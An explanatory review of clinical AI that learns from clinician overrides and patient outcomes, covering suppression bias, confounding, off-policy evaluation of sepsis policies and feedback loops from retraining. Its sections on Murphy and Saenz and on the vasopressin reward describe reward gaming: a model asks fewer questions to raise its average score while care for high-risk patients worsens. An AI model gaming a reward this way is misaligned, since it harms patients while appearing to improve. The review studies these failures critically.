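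Training alternates between the sums, making each as large as possible. The software first holds the reward model fixed and rates each clinician by how well the model predicts their responses. It then holds those ratings fixed and retrains the reward model, giving more weight to the responses of highly rated clinicians. The retrained model changes the ratings, and the cycle repeats. Singh and colleagues suggest updating the capability ratings weekly and the reward model monthly, and re-estimating both together every quarter.

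An override that reflects limited skill also counts for less towards the reward model than a judgment override does. The software has to infer the type of each override, which adds a third model to the cycle, one that depends on the other two. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the three models would settle on a stable answer.

The reward model also takes the payment contract as an input, on the view that the right action combines clinical and economic value. A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that an action is best for the patient. Clinics paid for outcomes may also train their staff differently, so separating the effect of payment from that of skill would require data from organisations with different contracts.

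The software can also use capability estimates to add help to a recommendation when it rates a clinician as inexperienced with a drug, which may prove more valuable than the weighting. Clinician B, the nurse practitioner, would see that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within range, along with a starting dose of 10 mg a day and a reminder to repeat the kidney tests on day 14. This addresses the reason for his override without changing the recommendation.

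### How new the idea is, and how well tested

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) makes it hard to accept Singh and colleagues' belief that they are the first to separate an annotator's competence from an annotator's preference in reward learning. It used the same kind of formula, with a β that depends on both the teacher and the question, and defined expertise as the ability to judge reliably, which is competence rather than preference. The researchers simulated four teachers with different specialties and trained programs to control two simple simulated bodies. Choosing the most expert teacher for each question, rather than a random one, raised the average score on a walking task from 259 to 890. On a pole-balancing task it rose from 396 to 756, though results varied widely across the five runs. The experiment shows how much it could help to know each teacher's expertise,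 but the researchers supplied that knowledge themselves. They noted that with real people an algorithm would have to estimate it.

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) had already inferred both expertise and preferences from the actions of simulated people. Its estimates of expertise were more accurate than those of a method that assumed everyone had the same preferences. It identified people with low expertise but could not distinguish between two levels within that group. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fitted a Bradley-Terry model with parameters for each annotator to real clinicians' judgments about mental health care. Those judgments were answers to a questionnaire-like dataset, not overrides during care.

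Singh and colleagues add the application to clinical overrides, the link to payment and the term "suppression bias". They said validation would follow separately, but none appears to have been published by October 2026. Their claims therefore rest on their reasoning and equations, which readers can check.

### Suppression bias with fifty clinicians

The paper's central claim is that capability weights prevent suppression bias. In its example of 50 clinicians and the SGLT2 inhibitor, 35 clinicians with low capability, about 0.2, override the recommendation and refer the patient to cardiology instead, while the 15 with high capability accept it.

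With equal weights (β = 1 for everyone), the reward model fits the 30% acceptance rate. The learned reward for starting the drug minus that for referring is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. Starting the drug, which is the correct advice, now ranks below referring, so the system stops recommending it.

Singh and colleagues say that capability weights restore the right order, but they give no values for b0 and b1. The following calculation, which is not theirs, applies their equations to their example and assumes that the software already has correct information about who is capable.

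The answer depends on how one reads the reward loss. The formula for a response contains β, and the loss multiplies the logarithm of that probability by β again. Read this way, capability enters twice, once as temperature and once as weight. When the two actions have equal scores, each acceptance by an expert pushes d up in proportion to β(high) squared, and each override by a low-capability clinician pushes it down in proportion to β(low) squared. The correct advice therefore ranks higher only if

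15 × β(high)² > 35 × β(low)²

so the ratio β(high)/β(low) must exceed the square root of 35/15, about 1.53.

But the probability in the paper's reward loss does not include capability. If β enters only once, the squares disappear and the ratio must exceed 35/15, or about 2.33. In the table, b0 is 1 and the experts' capability is 0.9.

| b1 | β(low) | β(high) | Ratio | Learned difference if β enters twice | Learned difference if β enters once, as a weight |
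|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.45 | 1.32 | −0.24 | −0.57 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.58 | +0.05 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.56 | +0.27 | +0.09 |

A positive difference means the correct advice ranks higher. Modest weights leave the correct advice suppressed under both readings of the loss. With b1 = 1, the two readings would produce systems that give opposite advice.

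The threshold also rises as experts become rarer. If only one of the 50 clinicians were an expert, the ratio would have to exceed 7 even with β entering twice. But with low capability at 0.2 and the expert at the maximum of 1, the ratio stays below 5 for any positive b0 and b1, so no choice of these constants could correct the recommendation.

Capability weights reduce suppression bias, but they remove it only when the gap in β is large enough for the balance of experts and non-experts at that site. The calculation therefore doesn't support Singh and colleagues' claim that their framework is "robust to suppression bias by construction". Sorting overrides by type could help. If the classifier recognised all 35 overrides as signs of limited skill and each counted as 0.4, they would total 14 against the experts' 15, which would restore the right order even without capability weights. But nobody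 has yet shown that the classifier can identify such overrides reliably.

### Overrides that the formula cannot explain

In another example, which exposes a deeper problem, Singh and colleagues imagine override rates for the same drug of 15% among experienced internists, 55% among mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% among early-career ones. They take the 15% as information about the drug and the rise to 80% as information about skill.

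The interpretation is sensible, but the formula cannot reproduce it. If the drug is the better choice, d is positive. Because β is always positive, the formula then predicts that every clinician accepts the drug more than half the time. Low capability can bring acceptance down towards 50% but never below it, yet the early-career group accepts the drug 20% of the time. The formula models lack of skill as random error, whereas these clinicians avoid the drug consistently and for the same reason.

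To fit such data, the model can lower either the early-career group's estimated capability or the drug's score. But even at zero capability, the group keeps the baseline weight b0, so each override still counts against the drug. A better model would probably include a separate term for how hard an action is for a particular clinician, so that a low acceptance rate could reflect difficulty without reducing the estimated benefit. The paper splits capability into the skill to carry out an action and an orientation towards good outcomes, but its loss functions still use a single number.

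*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows for consistent error in another way, using an algorithm that learns a trust value for each annotator, which can be negative. If someone reliably prefers the worse option, the algorithm reverses that person's answers and learns from them. This would be risky in a clinic, because a nurse practitioner who avoids starting a drug may still be right about which patients should stop taking it, and reversing all his answers would discard that knowledge.

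### Who counts as capable?

The calculation for the 50 clinicians assumed that their capabilities were known. In the framework, the software estimates capability from agreement with the reward model, and it trains the reward model on the clinicians it rates as capable. If the reward model starts out wrong, the software will rate clinicians who share its error as capable.

The same 50 clinicians show how this could happen. For the first four to eight weeks, Singh and colleagues would give all overrides equal weight, because a new platform has no history. The first reward model trained on those responses ranks referral above the drug, which matches the choice of the 35 clinicians who referred but not that of the 15 experts. Suppose the next step therefore rates the 35 at 0.9 and the 15 at 0.2, with b0 and b1 both equal to 1. If β enters once, as a weight, the learned difference falls from −0.85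 to −1.31, so the weighting that was supposed to correct the ranking pushes the drug further below referral. These ratings are invented, but their direction follows from the estimation rule.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this kind of loop in simulation, where they knew the right ranking. Their algorithm learned rewards and trust together, starting with equal trust in every annotator. It found the right ranking in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one who reversed every preference, but in none with one reliable annotator and three reversed ones. The researchers then tried every mixture of reliable, random and reversed annotators in groups of ten, and found what they call "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". The algorithm was right about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and near chance when the two were equal.

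The 35 clinicians correspond to the reversed annotators on this one question. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated annotators were wrong about everything, while a real clinician might handle most heart failure decisions well. But if the software rates capability across all of heart failure, good decisions about easier drugs would give a clinician a high weight, which would also apply to his override on the difficult one.

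Singh and colleagues raise the circularity objection themselves and accept that the loop could settle on an answer that reflects a bias the clinicians share. They therefore check the finished reward model against patient outcomes that were not used to train it. If the actions it scores highest are associated with worse outcomes, they reject the model and start again with stronger prior assumptions about who is capable. This is a reasonable safeguard if the developer can tell which outcomes the actions caused.

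Even with this reply, much of the objection holds, because the correction has to come from outside the loop. Stronger assumptions about capability would presumably be based on the credentials, specialty training and years of experience that Singh and colleagues use at the start. These would probably identify the right people in the 50-clinician example, but they are less dependable in general. In the ear-disease study, even professors were wrong more often than right when they rejected the AI's diagnosis. Experts can also share a bias, which the weights then amplify.

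A related dispute is whether the data could ever separate skill from preference, even with unlimited computing. Singh and colleagues say they can only do so if clinicians differ in capability, a condition that is necessary but may not be enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a result that when annotators differ, finding the underlying spread of preferences requires rankings of three or more options, not just choices between two. A clinical platform has an advantage because it records who made each choice and collects many choices from each person. Hosseini and colleagues prove that such data can determine both rewards and trust, except for their scale and whether everything is reversed. Their proof requires different annotators to judge some of the same pairs. Two clinicians rarely decide about the same patient on the same day, so a clinical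 system would have to treat similar patients as interchangeable, and the details it leaves out might be what led one clinician to refuse.

Measuring skill by agreement can also harm clinicians. Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that shows supervisors where clinicians' capability falls short. A doctor who correctly disagrees with a faulty recommendation could appear on it as having a skill gap. If she learns that accepting recommendations improves her rating, she has a reason to accept them, and developers will learn less about her judgment from her later responses.

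### Advice that disappears

Once the reward model ranks an action low enough, the system stops recommending it and no longer gets direct evidence about it, as with a hidden alert.

Singh and colleagues give an example in which referral is the right choice. An organisation has trained its clinicians to refer fewer patients to cardiology. The clinicians override the system's referral recommendations, so the reward model lowers the score of referral and the software suggests it less often. A small group of patients still needs a cardiologist, but nobody flags them. When their hearts fail, the records show a general deterioration and nothing links it to the missing referral advice. The usual indicators all look healthy because the reward model fits its data, clinicians override little and the capability estimates are stable.

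The evidence is less one-sided in the 50-clinician example. If the system recommends referral instead of the drug, an expert can reject the referral and start the drug, which creates a pair in the drug's favour. But the other 35 clinicians accept the referral, so the balance stays at 35 to 15 against the drug and its ranking does not recover. The system loses the most evidence when it withdraws a recommendation without replacing it, as it does for the patients who needed a cardiologist.

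Singh and colleagues propose showing some of the withdrawn recommendations again, which would let the software collect new responses, but slowly. If a recommendation suits 200 patients a month and the software shows it for 5% of them, it collects ten responses a month and takes five months to reach 50. About 35 of those would still be overrides if the clinicians had not changed. The new responses would correct the ranking only if something else changed too, such as inexperienced clinicians getting help or experts' responses getting much more weight.

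If the system stopped recommending the heart failure drug, a routine comparison with guidelines would reveal this sooner than waiting for overrides, because guidelines already support the drug. As a minimum, Singh and colleagues suggest weighting responses by experience or credentials and watching for a general shift towards simpler actions. A hospital could do both without estimating anyone's capability from overrides. Where no guideline covers the decision, the hospital would have to look at patient outcomes instead.

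## Patient outcomes as a teaching signal

Outcomes seem to offer a way to correct for mistaken overrides. A clinician may reject good advice out of habit or inexperience, but whether the patient then survives does not depend on anyone's opinion of the advice. Singh and colleagues see this as an advantage over chatbot training, where nobody finds out whether the answer an annotator preferred was better. But each patient receives only one course of treatment, so to learn from a death after an override, a system has to estimate whether the patient would have lived if the clinician had accepted the advice.

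### Why a correct override can look deadly

Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises because sicker patients receive different treatment from healthier ones. In an invented example, a drug lowers deaths in mild cases of a disease and raises them in severe cases, but the system recommends it to everyone. Clinicians correctly accept the advice for mild cases and override it for severe ones.

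| Cases | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Clinicians' response | Deaths in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 6% | 10% | Accept | 6% |
| Severe | 40% | 30% | Override | 30% |

A naive learner compares the 6% death rate after acceptance with the 30% rate after override and infers that overrides cause the extra deaths. With 1,000 patients in each group, the clinicians' choices lead to 360 deaths, but 460 patients would die if an update led clinicians to give everyone the drug. More data would not correct this error, because a million such records would show the same gap with greater apparent certainty.

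A dispute about septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure, shows how hard it is to separate a treatment's effect from the severity of a patient's illness. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise the pressure and may add a second drug, vasopressin. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes higher mortality among patients who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses, and attributes it to how sick they already were, not to the timing. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes a study that adjusted for differences between patients and still found lower odds of death when doctors started vasopressin within six hours (odds ratio 0.69). An AI system trained on patient outcomes could learn that starting vasopressin early helps or that timing makes no difference, depending on how its developers accounted for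 severity.

### Untested patients, lost patients and misleading measurements

Records have selective labels when a result exists only for patients whom someone chose to test. One example comes from research on the AI Clinician, the sepsis system from the earlier sections. Critics had calculated that 83.5% of patients in one of its databases had sepsis. That figure covers only 128,630 patients, because it leaves out 901,383 who had received no antibiotics or had no sample sent for microbiology. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) count those 901,383 as free of sepsis, which lowers the rate to 10.4%.

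Most of these patients probably had no infection. But the group would also include any patient whose infection the doctors missed, labeled as if the doctors had been right. A model trained on such labels partly learns which patients doctors suspect of infection.

Other outcomes arrive late or never. Singh and colleagues consider the ACCESS payment model, run by the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, the cleanest source of outcome labels for chronic disease. Payment depends on whether a patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year. A label can take months to arrive, and may never arrive for patients who change insurers or receive care elsewhere. Databases capture deaths and hospital admissions much better than symptoms and slow decline.

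Outcome data can miss even deaths. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when to start vasopressin, using death in hospital as the main outcome. A patient who went home and died a week later would count as a survivor. The researchers also had no information about how well survivors could later think or function.

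A proxy outcome is a measurement used in place of the result that matters, often because it is available sooner. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in intensive care as evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can lead to worse long-term survival. They also describe the common clinical practice of giving extra fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, even though too much may damage organs later. A system rewarded for improving the next set of readings would learn to do the same.

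### What causal methods can repair

Propensity weighting is meant to correct for how clinicians choose which patients get which treatment. Analysts estimate each patient's probability of receiving the treatment they got, then weight the patient by one divided by that probability. Suppose clinicians in the invented example sometimes depart from their usual choice.

| Cases | Accepted | Deaths after acceptance | Overridden | Deaths after override |
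|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild | 900 | 54 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 severe | 100 | 40 | 900 | 270 |

The raw death rates are 9.4% after acceptance and 28% after override. Weighting counts each of the 100 severe patients who got the drug ten times, so that they represent all 1,000. The estimated death rates are then 23% if everyone took the drug and 20% if nobody did, which are the true averages. But these averages do not show which patients should get the drug. If the hospital withdrew it, 400 of the 2,000 patients would die, compared with 360 if only mild cases received it. The analysts therefore also have to compare outcomes within each level of severity.

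The correction depends on several assumptions:

- the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome;
- every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment;
- "accepted" and "overridden" each refer to a reasonably consistent course of treatment.

If severity is missing from the record, every patient seems to have had a 50% chance of receiving the drug, so all the weights are equal and the estimates stay at 9.4% and 28%. In the first version of the example, the second assumption fails because no severe patient received the drug, so there is nobody to give extra weight to.

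The first assumption is especially hard to satisfy for overrides. Some of the most informative overrides happen because a clinician noticed something that is not in the record, and weighting cannot adjust for it.

Confounding is harder to handle when treatment lasts several days. Blood pressure at noon depends on the dose at six in the morning and influences the dose at six in the evening. Ignoring the noon reading leaves confounding in place, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way removes part of the morning dose's effect. G-methods address this problem. The parametric g-formula models how patients change from step to step and simulates everyone following a given treatment plan. A marginal structural model instead weights patients by the inverse probability of the whole sequence of treatments they received. Both need assumptions like those above at every step.

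Randomisation removes the need to record every influence, because if chance decides who gets the drug, severity cannot affect the choice, even if nobody measured it. The trial needs enough patients, treatments that clinicians consider acceptable for all of them, and follow-up that reliably captures their outcomes. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 6% with the conventional 80% power takes about 720 patients in each group. A trial with equal numbers of mild and severe cases would tend to find the drug harmful on average, so even a randomised result can mislead a system that applies it to everyone.

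### Checking an override-trained model against outcomes

Singh and colleagues use patient outcomes only to accept or reject a finished reward model, because they do not want to train it on a single objective that mixes outcomes with clinicians' judgments.

The invented drug shows how this test could fail. A correct reward model would rank withholding the drug highest for severe cases, and 30% of those patients would die, compared with 6% of patients with mild cases. A crude version of the test would reject the model because that choice goes with much worse outcomes. Singh and colleagues also expect outcomes to confirm which overrides came from a lack of skill, since those should lead to worse results. By the same reasoning, clinicians who correctly withheld the drug from the sickest patients would look unskilled.

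Singh and colleagues note that a hospital admission after a referral might have happened anyway, and that a patient who improves on a new heart drug may have improved because of a change in diuretic. They say the framework needs causal inference and name propensity weighting and g-methods, but they do not develop either for it. Missing outcomes also weaken the outcome check, because the framework is meant to prevent slow decline outside hospital, which is poorly recorded. The check is a sensible requirement, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a reward model trained on clinical overrides.

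### Two policies learned from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning gives outcomes a larger role because the program learns its policy directly from them. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is the best-known attempt in sepsis. The vasopressin study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, addressed a narrower decision. Both used old records for training.

| | AI Clinician | Vasopressin study |
|---|---|---|
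| State | One of 750 clusters of similar patient readings | The patient's baseline details and 14 hourly features |
| Time step | Four hours | One hour |
| Action | One of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses | Start vasopressin or do not |
| Reward | Survival to 90 days | Hospital death combined with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose |
| Policy | The action with the highest estimated value in each state | The choice with the highest expected total reward |

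The value of an action is the average reward that follows if doctors take it now and follow the policy afterwards. Sivaraman and colleagues describe the AI Clinician's method as policy iteration. The program estimates the values under its current policy, changes the policy to choose the highest-valued action in each state, and repeats until no change improves the policy.

Komorowski and colleagues limited the program to actions that clinicians had taken fairly often. In 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer of the patients had received the action it recommended. On average, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave. The researchers called it a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment.

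### Judging a policy that no one has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of patients whose doctors followed a different one. The AI Clinician's developers used importance sampling, which relies on the patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy. At each step, analysts divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that clinicians would. They multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight:

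weight = product over all steps of [P(action under the new policy) / P(action under clinicians)]

If the new policy always makes the same choice in a given situation, a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the clinician chooses differently. Stays in the AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 steps. If clinicians independently made the policy's choice 80% of the time at each step, about one patient in 23 would match it throughout. At 50%, it would be one in 16,384. Even a large database can therefore leave only a handful of patients with nonzero weight. Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides by the sum of the weights, which steadies the estimate but introduces some bias, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge.

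Jeter and colleagues, who criticized the AI Clinician, found that a policy of never giving any drug usually scored better than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method should be expected to produce this result, because only the healthiest patients receive treatment that matches such a policy. They added that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a model of their own and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

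The objection to the replication is fair, and the reply rules out the simplest form of the bias. But the reply also concedes that a policy can score well because of which patients' treatment happened to match it. A policy that gives more drug overall could still benefit from a subtler selection of patients within some states.

In another check, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient stays under the clinicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces the results of the care patients received, but it does not test the model's predictions about other treatment choices.

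Later research found problems in what such programs learn as well as in how researchers score them. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a concern that programs may overvalue rare actions for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die despite the usual treatment, so common actions get low values, while a rare action can get a high value from a few lucky survivors. If four of five patients survive after an unusual dose, that dose may look better than a common dose given to hundreds. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that grouping different kinds of patients into one state biases policies towards doing nothing. Confounding by indication can cause this, because the untreated patients in a mixed state are often healthier. The researchers reduced the problem by grouping patients on features related to their treatment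 and outcomes, and reported a range of acceptable doses instead of a single recommendation.

Newer algorithms have not settled the question. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that AI Clinician II beat both the original AI Clinician and human clinicians on three estimates of value, but all three were off-policy, meaning they were calculated from treatment decisions the AI did not make. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that reliable benchmarks of these systems are still hard to obtain.

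### What the vasopressin study adds

Kalimouttou and colleagues developed their rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the external patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug at a lower median norepinephrine dose than clinicians did (0.20 versus 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). After adjustment, care that matched the rule in a given hour was associated with lower odds of in-hospital death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

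The external testing is a strength, as are two falsification checks, which looked for associations that should not exist and found none. But all the evidence is observational. The E-value was 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both following the rule and death by a ratio of 1.46 each. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the data did not include the timing of antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

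The result also depended on the study's design. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight. In one health system, adding information about the hospital and unit moved the odds ratio to 0.87, and the interval just included 1, meaning no effect.

Murray and colleagues are particularly concerned about the reward. A death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added one, and these small rewards could accumulate over the hours. The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.99 per hour. At the start, a death at hour 120 therefore counted as a loss of about 6 points, less than the program could gain by reducing norepinephrine in each of the first seven hours. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, two large randomised trials, VASST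 and VANISH, confirmed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, without showing fewer deaths overall. The program could thus gain points for starting vasopressin whether or not more patients lived.

This gives a reason to doubt that the rule Kalimouttou and colleagues learned is the best one for survival, though it does not account for the odds ratio, which they calculated from deaths. Murray and colleagues propose a version of the reward in which the smaller points can never outweigh a death.

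They also consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence suggests. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. However, these trials did not test the learned rule, and timing may matter. Among less severely ill patients in VASST, 26.5% died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. This is weak support because it is a subgroup result from a trial with no overall benefit.

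A randomised trial called VASSPR tests the timing directly by comparing vasopressin started at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 with waiting until 0.4, according to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026. The trial tests two simple thresholds, so even a clear result would not validate the learned rule. A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, described in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, uses decision support in the health record to randomise patients to earlier or standard timing. If that works, the software that gives the advice could also produce unconfounded data about that advice.

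### Learning while patients use the system

Neither policy above was treating patients, so neither changed during use. The REINFORCE trial tested a policy that did adapt during use, on a much safer task. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues reported it in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024). They gave 60 people with diabetes electronic pill bottles and randomly assigned them to adaptive text messages or no messages. The program learned from the bottle data which kinds of message worked for each person and used this to choose later messages. Adherence was about 14 percentage points higher in the message group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 27 points.

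The task suits learning during use because the signal arrives quickly and a poorly chosen text does little harm. But the control group received no texts, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of adaptation from the benefit of getting messages at all. That would require a comparison with non-adaptive texts. Adherence is also a proxy, though it is closer to what a reminder is meant to achieve than blood pressure is to survival.

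### When a better average hides worse care

Even a correct and immediate outcome can teach bad habits. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model to question simulated patients and then choose an action. There were three tasks: reviewing repeat prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting an anticoagulant. Because the researchers wrote the simulators, they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions for every case. The outcome-only reward was:

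reward = value of the final action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

In the pain task, training raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285. The number of questions per case fell from 2.5 to 1.8, although the best procedure needed about 3.9. On high-risk cases, the score fell from 0.160 to 0.098. These figures are averages over three training runs, but the test set contained only two high-risk cases, so they illustrate the failure but don't measure how common it is.

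The way the reward is calculated helps explain this. Leaving out one question raises the reward by 0.03 per case, or 1.8 across 60 cases. If two of those cases are high-risk, the value of the final action could fall by 0.9 in each before the average reward got worse.

The prescription task showed a similar pattern. After the model had first learned from examples of careful questioning, outcome-only training raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered its high-risk score from 0.195 to 0.032. The average number of questions it asked fell from 2.8 to 1.3. These results come from one training run, and the high-risk scores are based on seven cases.

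Murphy and Saenz also tried giving the model credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the pain task, the average score rose to 0.313. The clearest gain was in 35 moderate-risk cases, where the share with at least one near-optimal attempt out of twelve rose from 38% under outcome-only training to 67%. The model still asked only 2.1 questions on average. In the anticoagulant task, the model asked too few questions when the credit was too small and more than the best procedure required when it was too large.

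The rewards were based on values the researchers had assigned by hand, and the simulated patients always answered accurately, so the experiments cannot show how often clinical agents would fail this way. But the average score improved while the agent's questions and its results on rare emergencies got worse, which is a good reason to examine both.

### The case for continual learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed reinforcement learning systems should never stop learning. They say real environments are too complex to learn fully in advance and keep changing. New situations arise, goals shift, and a system's own actions alter the world it learns from, as clinical advice alters patient outcomes. A fixed policy gets worse until someone notices and retrains it. They see little reason not to use a reward signal that is available after deployment.

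Their main examples of deployed systems come from outside medicine. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, collected feedback and updated its model in cycles of one and a half to two hours. The updated model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride company Lyft used online learning to match drivers with passengers and reported more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Before the worldwide release, Lyft tested the system by switching repeatedly between the old and new policies.

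Behdin and colleagues argue that even a fixed policy becomes unsafe as conditions change, in response to the objection that fixed policies are safer because people can test them thoroughly. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Their argument is a strong reason not to leave a clinical model alone for years, but a weaker reason to let one change itself, because scheduled retraining also responds to change and lets people test each version before it is used.

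Their position also requires a trustworthy reward signal, which much of medicine lacks. A programmer can delete a bad suggestion, and Lyft soon learns whether a ride took place. But a system that learned from 90-day survival and updated every two hours would go through 1,080 versions before the first patient's outcome was known. It could learn sooner from blood pressure or from whether clinicians accept its advice, but better blood pressure does not guarantee survival, and clinicians may accept advice because of automation bias. On present evidence, the risk to patients outweighs the case for continual learning for drug doses in intensive care. The case is much better for reminders, because feedback comes within a day and a person can ignore a bad message.

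## Retraining on outcomes the system has already changed

Once clinicians act on a system's advice, the advice becomes one of the causes of the patient's outcome. A contaminated outcome is one recorded after the system's advice had changed the patient's care. In most databases it looks the same as any other outcome. Updating the system less often does not by itself make outcomes safe to learn from.

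In machine learning, a performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate this with two hospital models. When a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission, so the prediction looks wrong. When a model predicts that a patient will die, the team may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death makes the prediction look right. Retraining on these outcomes creates a self-negating feedback loop for the readmission model and a self-fulfilling one for the mortality model.

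### A warning that removes its own evidence

In an invented example, a certain kind of patient has a 40% risk of deteriorating without early treatment, and treatment halves that risk. The model correctly predicts 40%, which is above the 30% threshold for an alert, and doctors follow 80% of the alerts. Of every 100 such patients, 80 receive the treatment and 16 of them deteriorate. The other 20 go untreated and 8 of them deteriorate. The database therefore shows a risk of 24%.

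A model retrained on these outcomes predicts 24%, which is below the alert threshold. The alerts stop, so the early treatment stops too, and the risk returns to 40%. The next retraining brings the alerts back.

| Version | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients treated early | Deteriorations recorded per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 80% | 24 |
| 2 | 24% | No | 0% | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 80% | 24 |

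Every second version results in 16 extra deteriorations per 100 patients, although neither the disease nor the treatment has changed. The pattern would be less regular in real hospitals, because doctors treat some patients without an alert and developers often keep older data.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same loop can mislead people who evaluate a model without retraining it. In its example, a model predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Doctors respond to the warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the most successful treatment can therefore look the least accurate, and a hospital might abandon an effective warning system.

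### A prognosis that comes true

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the self-fulfilling loop with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After five years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for these patients. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital can't learn this from its data because none of them received it.

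The error in the table's self-negating loop eventually becomes visible, because the true risk reappears when treatment stops. Nothing similar reveals the error in the ECMO loop. Routine monitoring can also mislead, by making a useful sepsis warning look badly calibrated and a harmful ECMO rule look accurate.

### What a retrained model estimates

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two quantities. Y is the outcome, X is the patient's initial data and ρ₀ (rho) is the first risk score.

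- The first model estimates E[Y | X], the risk before anyone uses a score.
- Its replacement estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))], the risk when someone has calculated the first score and given it to people who can act on it.

The 24% in the example correctly estimates the second quantity. It becomes an error when the hospital removes the first model and treats 24% as the risk without an alert. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see the danger from a risk score and take patients off the drug. If developers then train a new model on the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the new model underestimates the drug's danger.

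Their analysis of repeated updating rests on several assumptions:

- the score uses data from before doctors act, while the outcome depends on the patient's condition afterwards;
- a higher score leads to more intervention, and more intervention lowers the risk;
- each model completely replaces the previous one, and its developers use only the latest period's initial data and outcomes, not earlier periods or the changes doctors made in between;
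- each period brings new patients of the same kind, and doctors respond to scores in the same way.

For the long-run results, they also assume that every model estimates its target perfectly. Better algorithms or more of the same data would therefore not remove the bias.

Under these assumptions, each new score is a function of the previous one, ρ(new) = h(ρ(old)), and h slopes downwards because a higher score prompts more treatment. Suppose untreated risk is 40% and doctors respond in proportion to the score, so that a score of 24% leads them to reduce the risk by 24% of its value. Then h(ρ) = 0.4 × (1 − ρ), and successive versions of the model predict 40%, 24%, 30.4%, 27.8% and 28.9%, settling at about 28.6%. The predictions then match the recorded outcomes, but those outcomes include the effect of the treatment that the scores prompted, and the untreated risk is still 40%.

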